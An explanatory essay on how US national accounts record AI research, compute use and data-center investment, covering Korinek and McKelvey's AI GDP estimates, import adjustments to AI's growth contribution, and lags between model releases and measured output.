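BEA values films, books and music by the income it estimates they will bring in, discounted by 7 percent a year, rather than by what they cost to make. It applies average ratios to whole categories of works instead of valuing each one. For example, a film that earns $100 million a year for four years, after selling costs, would be worth about $339 million under this method. An AI model that cost $100 million to train and earned the same income would enter the accounts at about $100 million.

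BEA could in principle value AI models as it does films, by discounting the future income they are expected to earn. That would help with models that developers sell, but a model that never leaves the company has no sales income to discount. Statisticians would have to guess how much the model will improve later products, and the developer may not know that either.

### One unit of compute

Suppose a unit of compute costs a developer $10 to run and would sell for $20. Of the $10, $4 pays for electricity and other purchased inputs, and the other $6 covers wages and wear on the chips. How much the unit adds to GDP depends on who uses it.

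If a household buys a developer's AI product for $20, consumer spending rises by $20. Statisticians get the same total when they add up each company's value added, which the draft *System of National Accounts 2025* (2024) defines as output minus intermediate consumption. If the developer bought $4 of inputs from suppliers, it adds $16 and the suppliers add the other $4.

Now suppose a travel company buys the unit. It sells $100 worth of vacations to households and already spends $40 on other inputs, so its value added is $60. If it pays $20 for AI and sells no more vacations than before, its value added falls to $40. This cancels the $20 that the developer and its suppliers added, so GDP doesn't change. If the AI helps the company sell $25 more, GDP rises by $25, all of it as spending on vacations.

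The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 rules, describes cloud computing as mainly intermediate consumption. When a reviewer complained that the chapter didn't mention AI services, its editors proposed adding "artificial intelligence computing services" to the cloud computing section, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*. With that addition, a business's per-token payments for a model would clearly count as intermediate consumption.

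The draft makes exceptions for software licenses that last more than a year and for one-year licenses that renew automatically, which it treats as assets of the buyer. A travel company with such a license would be investing $20, and GDP would rise by $20. A yearly subscription to an AI model could be hard to classify because it may look like both a software license and a cloud service.

A purchase also counts as investment if the buyer uses it for research. If a drug company spends $20 on AI to look for new drugs, statisticians record that $20 research cost as investment. If a foreign customer spends $20 on AI, the sale is an export and raises US GDP, even if the AI doesn't help the customer produce more.

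If the developer uses the unit for its own research, investment rises by $10 plus the return on the chips, but if its staff use it for routine office work, GDP doesn't rise. Under the European Union's version of the rules, services count if a company supplies them to others, but things it makes for itself count only if they are goods or investments, so an email that a model drafts for the developer's own accountants doesn't count.

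| Who uses the unit | What the accounts record | Change in US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household that pays | Consumer spending | +$20 |
| A household on a free plan | Nothing | $0 |
| A travel company whose sales stay the same | Intermediate input | $0 |
| A travel company that sells $25 more | Intermediate input, and more vacations | +$25 |
| A drug company, for research | Part of the drug company's R&D investment | +$20 |
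| A foreign company | Export | +$20 |
| The developer, for research | The developer's R&D investment | About +$10 |
| The developer, for office work | Nothing | $0 |

The table assumes that nothing else in the economy changes and that the compute is in the United States. If the developer rented chips abroad for its research, statisticians would subtract the rent as an import, and little of the $10 would remain.

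When a developer keeps compute for its own research, GDP can fall or rise, depending on who would otherwise have used it. GDP falls by about $10 if the developer takes a unit from a paying household, but rises by about $10 if it takes the unit from a travel company that was getting no benefit from it. The same compute counts for twice as much in a drug company's research as in the developer's own, because the drug company pays the market price.

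Whenever the developer does the research itself, the entry is about $10, whether the research leads nowhere or produces a model that doubles the speed of all later research. The accounts therefore record internal research but not the value of its result, which enters GDP only when someone sells a product made with its help.

### Where the numbers come from

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) treats whoever paid for research as its owner. It learns what companies spend on research mainly from annual surveys by the National Science Foundation. The survey results take time to arrive, so for the most recent year BEA extrapolates from the research expenses that publicly traded companies report. It uses their quarterly reports in the same way to estimate each quarter. BEA publishes its first estimate for a quarter, the "advance" estimate, before it has those reports, so that estimate relies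 on "judgmental trends".

Until November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Suppose a private developer triples its research spending from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year when listed companies raise theirs by 10 percent. BEA's early estimate would in effect assume that the developer's spending also rose by 10 percent, to $11 billion, and would miss the other $19 billion until the survey results came in. The missing amount is only 0.06 percent of US output but most of the developer's spending. Anthropic now has to publish its research expenses every quarter, which should make BEA's early estimates slightly more accurate.

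Even a perfect estimate of one company's AI research would be hard to see in the published tables. BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) puts US investment in intellectual property, which includes research, software and entertainment, at $1,714 billion in 2025, up 6.8 percent from 2024. Anthropic's research compute ran at about $12 billion a year in the first half of 2026, which would be 0.7 percent of that total. A cut in one pharmaceutical company's research could easily offset an increase of that size. BEA publishes a quarterly figure for all business research but no quarterly figures for its parts, because the data aren't good enough.

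Software that a company writes for its own use may cause a larger error. BEA estimates this investment from the number of programmers and their wages, and assumes they spend half their time on new software. It adds other costs largely in proportion to pay, using ratios mainly from the Economic Census, a large survey of US businesses.

Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers who earn $200,000 each. BEA would record half of their wages, $100 million, as wages for new software. If the company replaced half of the programmers with AI agents that did the same work, the recorded wages would fall to $50 million. BEA's estimate of other costs would also fall, at least until it updated its ratios. Measured investment in software would therefore shrink even though the company was writing as much software as before.

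This should matter less for frontier models themselves. When a company develops software in order to sell copies, BEA counts that software as research, so a model trained for customers would probably count as research too. A model that only the developer's staff will use is harder to classify. If BEA treated it as in-house software, its recorded value could depend more on how many programmers the developer employs than on how much compute it uses.

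### Research measured by its inputs

BEA also needs a deflator to measure research in real terms. The results of own-account research have no price, so BEA uses the prices of inputs, such as researchers' pay and supplies, and adjusts for productivity. It calculates this deflator for only two groups, the scientific research industry and all other private industries, so the deflator would hardly change if one developer's researchers suddenly became twice as productive.

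Suppose a developer increases its research spending from $10 billion to $12 billion. The prices of its inputs rise by 5 percent, and BEA's productivity adjustment reduces this to 4 percent. Measured research then grows by 15 percent (12 ÷ 1.04 = 11.5). If AI had made each researcher and chip twice as productive, the true growth would be 129 percent (2 × 12 ÷ 1.05 = 22.9).

BEA adjusts the price of packaged software for quality, using studies that estimate how much of a product's price comes from its features. These studies need prices from actual sales, so BEA can't use the same method for a model that nobody can buy.

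When statisticians use the wrong deflator for AI that businesses buy as an input, the errors cancel out in total real GDP. Suppose they estimate that a travel company bought 20 units of AI this year, when it bought 40 after accounting for improvements in quality. They underestimate the developer's output by 20 units and the travel company's inputs by the same amount. As a result, they attribute too little growth to AI companies and too much to their customers. A wrong deflator for AI can distort total real GDP only when the AI counts as final output, which means consumer subscriptions, exports and investment, including research.

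The 2025 rules will do little to change this. They recognize data as an asset, but companies that collect their own data will value it at cost, as they do research. BEA's *Toward Economics Statistics On* tests the new rule and finds that the economy would have grown 0.07 percentage points a year faster between 2002 and 2024, which adds up to about 1.5 percent of GDP over the 22 years.

The practice problems a model writes for its successor may not count as data, because the United Nations draft defines data as information from observing phenomena. The draft groups AI itself with software. Whichever category statisticians choose, they would still start from what the developer spent.

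### An estimate of the AI economy

The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have tried to measure what these rules leave out. Their paper, *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), estimates how much AI the United States produced from 2023 to 2025 and how fast that output grew after adjusting for quality. Korinek is at the University of Virginia and also works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did this work in a separate role. McKelvey is at the Bank of Canada.

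One estimate of spending on AI compute starts with electricity because, for a given mix of chips, computing rises with power use. Projections of data centers' power use, combined with what is known about the chips inside, are used to calculate how many hours each type of chip ran. Multiplying those hours by rental prices gives spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. A separate estimate based on chip sales roughly agrees after adjusting for its worldwide coverage.

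They then have to divide the compute between research and customers. There are hardly any data on this, so they assume an equal split.

They estimate what they call AI GDP from spending by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and human labor, exports AI services to everyone else, and invests in new models. They assume that each dollar spent on compute to serve customers brings in $1.50 of revenue. AI that helps build other AI isn't exported, so its compute counts as part of the investment in models.

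| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Electricity and labor, subtracted | −4.2 | −10.6 | −23.2 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The 2025 figure is about 0.8 percent of US output, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It is not an amount missing from official GDP, because most of the services in it are inputs that other businesses use up, and official statistics already include the rest under various headings.

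### Why real growth is so much faster

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145 percent each year, while real AI GDP, which adjusts for changes in price and quality, grew by about 2,600 percent, or 27-fold. Together, these figures imply that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about 91 percent a year (2.45 ÷ 27 = 0.09).

For AI services, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. They group models by test score and track the lowest price in each group. This price fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models also used 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, and longer answers are not necessarily better. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves a 16-fold gain, equivalent to a price decline of 94 percent. Spending rose 2.45-fold, so the quantity of AI services rose about 39-fold.

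A different deflator applies to research. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by about 65 percent a year, so the same chips can do almost three times as much each year. The physical compute used in research also tripled each year, so the combined gain was nearly ninefold a year.

Averaging the two gives growth in AI production of about 2,290 percent in 2024. The method of averaging matters at such extreme rates. A Fisher index, the kind BEA uses for GDP, combines one calculation at the old year's prices with another at the new year's prices. Applied to the same two growth rates, it gives about 1,750 percent. (Korinek and McKelvey do use a Fisher index for AI GDP, which also subtracts slow-growing inputs such as electricity and therefore grows faster.)

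The assumed equal split has only a modest effect on these totals. If two thirds of the compute had gone to research, as at Anthropic in early 2026, AI GDP in 2025 would have been about $236 billion instead of $251 billion, and production would have grown by about 1,790 percent in 2024. But because the split is an assumption, the estimates can't show whether developers were moving compute from customers to research.

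The estimates also exclude models that developers don't release. The price index covers only models on sale, and a new group of top models enters it a month after one of them first appears on the market. If a developer had a model twice as good that it used only internally, the figures for AI services would be the same.

Another weakness is the assumption that developers' profit margins stay stable. If margins rise, prices fall more slowly than the cost of producing AI, so combining compute spending with a price index gives the wrong quantity. Anthropic's margins rose sharply in the year to early 2026, when it earned $6.84 per dollar of serving costs. The $1.50 assumption may have been reasonable for 2025, but for 2026 it would badly underestimate what at least one large developer earned from its services.

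### How much growth could GDP be missing?

As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if the quality gains in AI had passed fully into the final products people buy. Four percent of US output is about $1.2 trillion, nearly five times nominal AI GDP in 2025.

The gains in AI output are unlikely to have passed through fully to final output. A travel company whose AI answers customers' questions at one-sixteenth of the cost doesn't sell 16 times as many vacations. It may save some money, but it still needs hotel rooms and customers with time off. The authors don't claim that growth was this high, and they call the link between AI output and final output poorly understood.

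A narrower calculation covers only research, which counts as final output, so its deflator can affect real GDP. Suppose BEA records all the research compute in the table as investment, treating its prices as roughly unchanged, and then switches to Korinek and McKelvey's deflator for research. At 2024 prices, the switch would add about 1 percentage point to GDP growth in 2025. At 2025 prices, it would add only 0.1 points, because the new deflator makes 2024's research look very small. A Fisher index gives a result in between, roughly half a point.

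That would be a noticeable correction, but it assumes that when training a given model takes a third as much compute, the same compute produces three times as much value. A developer that can train last year's model with a third of the compute wants a better model, not three copies of the old one, and the deflator doesn't measure how much more the better model is worth.

This is also the main objection to the 2,600 percent figure, because its quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and a model can get much better at tests without becoming much more useful at work. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this, and add that people often use a more powerful model than the task needs. A frontier model's ability to prove theorems adds little when someone uses it to fix the spelling in an email. A self-published response, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, therefore proposes reading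 the figure as growth in what AI could produce, with uncertainty ranges around it.

Another reason for caution is that economists have blamed slow growth on poor measurement before. Official statistics were slow to include cell phones, so they overstated annual growth in the price of telephone service by about 2.3 percentage points. They also understated how fast computer chips were getting cheaper. When productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, some economists suspected that GDP was missing the value of the internet. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) found that the errors were real but much too small to explain the slowdown. The slowdown also did not vary across countries as this explanation would predict.

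Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings and don't claim that the error from AI is large enough today to change headline GDP materially. Their reply is about the future. Better chips and free online services helped people do things, so people's time and attention limited the gains. AI might eventually replace human labor instead of assisting it, which would remove that limit. Customers would then compare the price of AI with a person's wage instead of with the price of last year's model, so prices might fall more slowly. Growth in AI capacity would then show up in GDP much more directly.

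The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case that GDP would miss such a change. If AI did the work of millions of employees and companies sold the results, the sales would appear in GDP even with imperfect deflators. A commenter on Import AI, a newsletter that covered the work, made the related point that GDP is a trailing indicator, which measures what has already happened and was never meant as a warning. The error could still be large if prices for AI services kept collapsing, or if the AI worked inside the companies that built it.

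### A satellite account for AI

Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to publish a satellite account for AI, a separate set of tables that brings together spending now scattered across cloud computing, software and other industries. The account would leave headline GDP unchanged and could report spending on AI compute, the physical amount of compute, and quality-adjusted output. Because the estimates start from compute instead of revenue, they would include free services, which GDP largely misses. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper, uses existing national accounts to do something similar for investment in the European Union.

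R&D entered GDP by way of a satellite account. BEA first examined one in 1994, expanded it in 2002, published another in 2006, and began counting R&D as investment in the main accounts in 2013. An AI account that took 19 years would arrive far too late if AI kept progressing at anything like its recent pace. Agencies could publish a rough satellite account for AI much sooner, because BEA wouldn't have to change the definition of GDP.

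According to Import AI, the two economists also recommend that agencies, companies and universities work together to collect data on how developers divide their compute between training and inference. These data would replace the least certain assumption in their estimates and show when a developer was shifting compute toward research. But staff use of a model is also inference, so the data would have to record inference for customers separately.

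## What does data-center spending reveal about internal research?

AI research runs on chips in data centers, and companies now spend enough on data centers to affect GDP. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from company earnings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, or about 2.2 percent of US output.

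| Company | January to September 2026 | Expected in all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $176 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $83 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $497 billion | $720–740 billion |

The nine-month figures come from the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). They cover only purchases of property and equipment, while Fitzgerald also counts some leases and gets $515 billion. The four companies spent $257 billion in the same months of 2025, an annual rate of about 1.1 percent of US output. Their spending as a share of US output has therefore roughly doubled in a year.

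These totals measure AI investment in the United States only roughly. The four companies also build abroad, and about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to businesses other than its cloud division, AWS. But the totals also leave out other large builders. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center by power capacity, at about 946 megawatts. At Dylan Patel's prices, that much compute costs $9 billion to $14 billion a year.

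One developer's research is small compared with this data-center spending. Anthropic's research compute cost about $12 billion at an annual rate in the first half of 2026. Building the data centers for it would cost several times as much up front, because servers last about six years. Even if that came to $50 billion, it would be only 7 percent of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026.

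### How a data center enters GDP

When a company builds a data center, statisticians count the building, the power equipment and the computers as investment. They then subtract whatever came from abroad, because GDP covers only domestic production. The subtraction cancels the foreign part of the investment figure, so it doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) gives the example of a store that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. US GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

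Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of a data center's cost, and much of it is imported from Asia and Mexico. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that imports account for close to 90 percent of spending on computers, 80 percent on communication equipment and 10 percent on construction. The table applies these shares to a hypothetical $10 billion data center.

| Part | Cost | Import share | Imports | Added to US GDP |
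|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $6.5 billion | 90% | $5.85 billion | $0.65 billion |
| Networking equipment | $1 billion | 80% | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $2.5 billion | 10% | $0.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | 69% | $6.9 billion | $3.1 billion |

The building and its power supply are a quarter of the cost but nearly three-quarters of what the project adds to GDP. The table probably overstates their contribution a little because it also applies Furman's share for construction to power equipment.

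GDP growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. A country that builds one such data center every year adds $3.1 billion to GDP each year, but the projects contribute to growth only in the first year. If national data-center spending rises by $300 billion in a year, the increase equals 0.9 percent of a $33 trillion economy, but it adds only 0.3 percentage points to growth because 69 percent of the money goes to imports.

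How the chips are used matters only later, when depreciation on research chips counts toward R&D investment.

### Why estimates range from most of US growth to none

Estimates of how much of US growth in 2025 came from AI investment ranged from zero to 92 percent, largely because economists treated imports differently. The higher estimates count all or most of the investment, while the lower ones subtract imported equipment.

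| Estimate | Period | Contribution to US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | First half of 2025 | 1.3 points | Apparently not |
| St. Louis Fed | First nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth | Apparently not |
| Joseph Politano | 2025 | 0.2 of 2.2 points | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" | Yes |
| TD Securities | 2025 | About zero | Yes |
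| Federal Reserve Board economists | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points | Yes, in part |
| Menzie Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Yes |

The 1.3 points come from the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, which doesn't mention an adjustment for imports. ColoradoBiz reports the St. Louis Fed figure and says that Hannah Rubinton, an economist who helped produce it, stands by it. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025* reports the estimates by Goldman Sachs and the economic analyst Politano.

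In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment added 0.7 percentage points to growth, its largest contribution up to then, while imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted 1.3 points, according to TD Securities figures in FXStreet's *US GDP*. After adjusting for these imports, AI seemed to lower growth by 0.6 points.

A negative estimate like this partly reflects timing. Imported chips still in a warehouse count as inventory, which offsets the subtraction for imports. An estimate that counts only imports and investment in finished equipment omits that inventory, so AI appears to reduce growth until companies install the chips.

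Federal Reserve Board economists produced the estimate for early 2026. In Axios' account, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the 0.73 points seem to be what remained after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The contribution before that subtraction would then have been about 1.2 points, more than half of that quarter's growth.

In the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at a revised annual rate of 4.3 percent. Imports of AI equipment subtracted from that growth, but investment in computers and software added about as much, according to the economist Menzie Chinn in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) puts the subtraction at about 1.5 points and concludes that AI investment is holding back the US economy, but this leaves out what the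 investment added. Kommersant also reports that companies were buying some equipment early to avoid a tariff due to take effect in December.

Goldman Sachs says official statistics also undercount investment in semiconductors. If a company imports $1 billion of chips and statisticians record the import but not the investment, GDP appears to fall by $1 billion even though US production hasn't changed. Goldman forecasts that AI investment will add 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027 if semiconductors are included and 0.2 points if they aren't, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026).

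Economists also have to choose what to count as AI, since national accounts have no AI category. James Knightley of the bank ING includes trade in computer services, which covers foreign subscriptions to American AI models. He attributes all growth in this trade to AI, which he says is probably too aggressive. This assumption makes little difference to the total, because US exports of computer services ran at only about $22 billion a year in mid-2026.

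Adding up investment and subtracting imports still doesn't show what would have happened without the AI boom. Furman, an economist, tried to estimate this with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. He puts US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the part of this spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The effect was 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices included.

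Data centers may also displace other projects by raising interest rates and competing for construction workers. Furman finds that private investment outside data centers, computers and communication equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. His simulation relies on one model and leaves out any productivity gains from AI, but it explains how the United States can build data centers on a historic scale while GDP stays close to its earlier path.

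Some of the increase in spending comes from higher prices. Computer prices had fallen for decades but rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. If a company spends 30 percent more on servers that cost 13 percent more, it gets only 15 percent more servers.

### The same chips can serve customers or run research

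Capital spending sets a rough limit on internal research because experiments need chips, but it reveals little about how much research happens within that limit. A developer can use the same server for customers in the afternoon and for experiments at night, and the split doesn't affect investment statistics. At Patel's estimate of what Anthropic earns per megawatt, a data center the size of Colossus 2 could bring in about $47 billion a year from customers, or nothing if its owner used it all year to train models.

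Cloud companies' revenue can include spending on internal research, because some of their customers are AI developers. When Anthropic rents chips from Google to train a model that it never releases, Google reports the rent as cloud revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 103 percent at Google Cloud and 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, and by 39 percent at AWS. Customers are clearly paying for much of the new capacity, but this growth could reflect internal research as easily as demand from banks and hospitals.

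Token counts have a similar weakness. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier. The total doesn't show how many went to paying customers, to free features in Google Search or to Google's own programmers.

Revenue from AI models is more informative, because a developer doesn't earn any from its own research. If capital spending kept rising while model revenue stayed flat, the new chips might be going to internal research. In 2026, however, Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster than the cloud companies' investment. Fast sales growth doesn't rule out a large research program. We know from Anthropic's published accounts that about two-thirds of its compute went to research and internal use, which no investment figure would have shown.

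### Research, overbuilding or delays?

Even if model revenue did stay flat while spending rose, the reason might be that companies built more data centers than anyone needed, or that the new ones aren't running yet. Each explanation implies a different level of capacity use.

Suppose a developer pays for 1,000 megawatts of compute while its revenue stays at $20 billion a year. If each megawatt that serves customers earns $50 million a year, customers use 400 megawatts. If the data centers draw enough power to keep 900 megawatts of chips busy, about 500 megawatts are used for something else, probably research. If all 1,000 are connected but only 450 are busy, the company has built too much. If only 450 are connected and all are busy, construction is late.

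The result depends heavily on the assumed $50 million of revenue per megawatt. If competition cuts the price of AI in half, serving the same $20 billion of sales takes 800 megawatts, and customers account for nearly all the busy chips. Free users also take up capacity without adding revenue. An outsider therefore needs to know both revenue per megawatt and power use, and developers rarely publish either.

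The price of renting a chip helps identify overbuilding. When data centers have empty capacity, their owners compete for tenants and rents fall. Rents stay high when developers are using every available chip for research, but also when construction delays or strong demand from customers make chips scarce. Rents for a particular chip also fall when a better one comes out, so it is more useful to compare rents for the same amount of computing under contracts of the same length.

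Contracts can help show whether a developer is doing a lot of internal research, has ordered too much capacity or is waiting on late construction. A developer with a lot of research to run will renew its leases and look for more capacity even when its sales are flat. One that has ordered too much will try to cancel orders, postpone deliveries or rent the chips to someone else. When construction is late, the supplier misses its delivery date, and the developer may not have to pay until the chips arrive.

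| Explanation for flat revenue | Capacity in use | Chip rents | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Nearly all | High | Developers renew and expand |
| Overbuilding | Much of it idle | Falling | Developers cancel, postpone or sublet |
| Construction delays | Nearly all that is connected | High | Suppliers deliver late |

These signs are less clear in practice. A payment doesn't prove that the chips are busy, since some of Anthropic's contracts have minimum charges. Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, according to Amodei, a developer that has ordered too much compute gives the surplus to its researchers.

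Evidence from late 2026 suggests a shortage of compute. Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity, and rising computer prices are hard to reconcile with a glut, although these are purchase prices, not rents. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. This delay reduced capital spending, so a delay doesn't always produce rising investment and flat revenue.

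Large orders for future capacity don't establish how much of it will go to internal research, because a company can change how it plans to use that capacity. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. These commitments cover compute capacity, inventory and energy, and Alphabet doesn't report how much of the compute is for Google DeepMind's research. Meta has agreed to lease data centers in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion, with the leases starting in 2028 and 2029. Spending on such buildings reflects what a company expected to need several years later and shows little about what its researchers are doing now.

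### Faster research on the same chips

A developer can also speed up its research without spending more on data centers. A developer with 1,000 megawatts split evenly between customers and research could move 250 from customers to research. Its research compute would grow by half, though its revenue might fall. If it instead finds a way to run the same experiments with half the compute, it can run twice as many on the original 500 megawatts without losing revenue.

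Companies expect such savings to be large. Meta, for example, told investors that its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run, but that it expects to make the model more than 10 times as cost-efficient within a year. This is a forecast from a company that needs to justify its spending, and part of the gain may come from newer chips. Still, a tenfold gain on existing chips would let Meta's researchers run ten times as many copies of Muse without new investment.

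The saving has an even larger effect when AI finds the better algorithms. Korinek and McKelvey estimate a nearly ninefold yearly gain in research, to which better algorithms contributed a factor of almost three. If AI researchers doubled that factor, the yearly gain would be nearly 18-fold with the same spending on chips. Something like this may already have begun at Anthropic, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found there.

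Better algorithms might still show up in capital spending eventually. The White House report describes Jevons' paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently, as happened with coal in the 19th century. If each chip can do twice as much valuable research, a developer has more reason to buy chips. But the developer can install a better algorithm on all its servers within days, while a new data center takes a year or more to build. By the time the investment appeared in GDP, the developer might have trained several more models on the chips it already had.

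## How far could capability run ahead of measured output?

If a developer's models improve at a steady rate, the internal–public gap is easy to calculate:

internal–public gap = rate of progress × release delay

With a four-month release delay, the gap is 5 points when models improve by 15 index points a year and 20 points when they improve by 60, even if no developer hoards models. To keep the gap at 5 points at the faster rate, a developer would have to release each model after one month instead of four.

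When the rate is changing, the gap equals the progress made during the delay. If the pace rises evenly from 15 to 60 points a year over twelve months, it averages 52.5 over the last four, so a four-month delay produces a gap of 17.5 points at the end. An outsider who tracked only released models would then measure a pace of 45 points a year, because those models follow the same curve four months late.

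The formula also describes companies trying to catch up. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points since January 2026, which implies progress of about 24 points a year. Brinton estimated a smaller gap inside Anthropic, about 5 points, but used a different index.

### From a new model to a GDP figure

After an AI company releases a model, other companies have to start using it and change how they work before it can raise output much. Statisticians then have to measure that output.

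In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of US businesses with employees used AI for at least one business function, according to the Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, a pace of about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, half of them would use AI by late 2029.

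The newest figures may not be fully comparable with the older ones. Willison's (2026) *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* explains that an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question from October 19. In the first survey after the change, the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. An earlier change made a bigger difference. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest companies said yes that September. By the following February, around 30 percent said yes to the broader question.

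Large companies are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms that use it understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI at 18 percent in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

The survey also counts a company that drafts one email with a chatbot the same as one that runs thousands of agents. Spending is far more uneven than use. In October 2026, the median company among more than 85,000 customers of the payments platform Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1 percent spent $10,200, according to Inc. Russia. Ramp's chief economist estimates that this top 1 percent provides 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. These figures leave out free tools and employees' personal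 subscriptions, but a company that spends $16 a month per employee probably hasn't changed the way it works very much.

Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. In surveys up to early May 2026, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual share in early October was slightly higher. In 2023, businesses were too optimistic. They expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's summary of a BEA working paper.

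Reorganizing work takes longer than starting to use a model. In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 86 percent used AI, but only 18 percent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These businesses had all been through a Goldman Sachs training program, so they aren't typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

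Publication adds the shortest delay. BEA's first estimate for July to September 2026, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), came out on October 29. The second followed on November 25, and The Rio Times gives December 23 as the date of the third. Each new estimate can revise the growth figure. BEA (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent in August and raised it to 2.2 percent at the end of September. A government shutdown can also delay the figures. After the 2025 shutdown, BEA (2025) canceled its first estimate for that year's third quarter and published no figure for the quarter until December 23.

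The table follows one model through these steps. The lengths are assumptions, though the surveys make them plausible.

| Step | Time since the step before | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff start using the model | – | January 2027 |
| The developer releases it | 4 months | May 2027 |
| An insurance company starts using it | 6 months | November 2027 |
| The insurer finishes reorganizing its work | 12 months | November 2028 |
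| BEA publishes the first GDP estimate for that quarter | 3 months | Late January 2029 |

By then, 25 months have passed, and the developer's best model has improved by another 31 points if it gains 15 points a year, or by 125 points if it gains 60. The release delay accounts for only four of those months, so an immediate release would still leave 21 months between the model's first use and the GDP figure.

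The chain can be much shorter for customers who already use AI. A software company that built its work around Claude can switch to a new version the day it comes out and benefit that week. These customers also spend the most, so a simple average across businesses overstates the delay for the part of the economy where AI matters most.

### Three two-year cases

How much does holding models back affect GDP? The following example compares three developers that make the same internal progress but sell different amounts. All the numbers are invented:

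1. Each developer starts with a model that scores 100 and earns $60 billion a year from it. Every four months it finishes a model that scores 10 points higher.
2. Each spends $60 billion a year on research, which BEA records as investment at cost.
3. Every 10-point improvement in the model on sale raises annual revenue by 25 percent.
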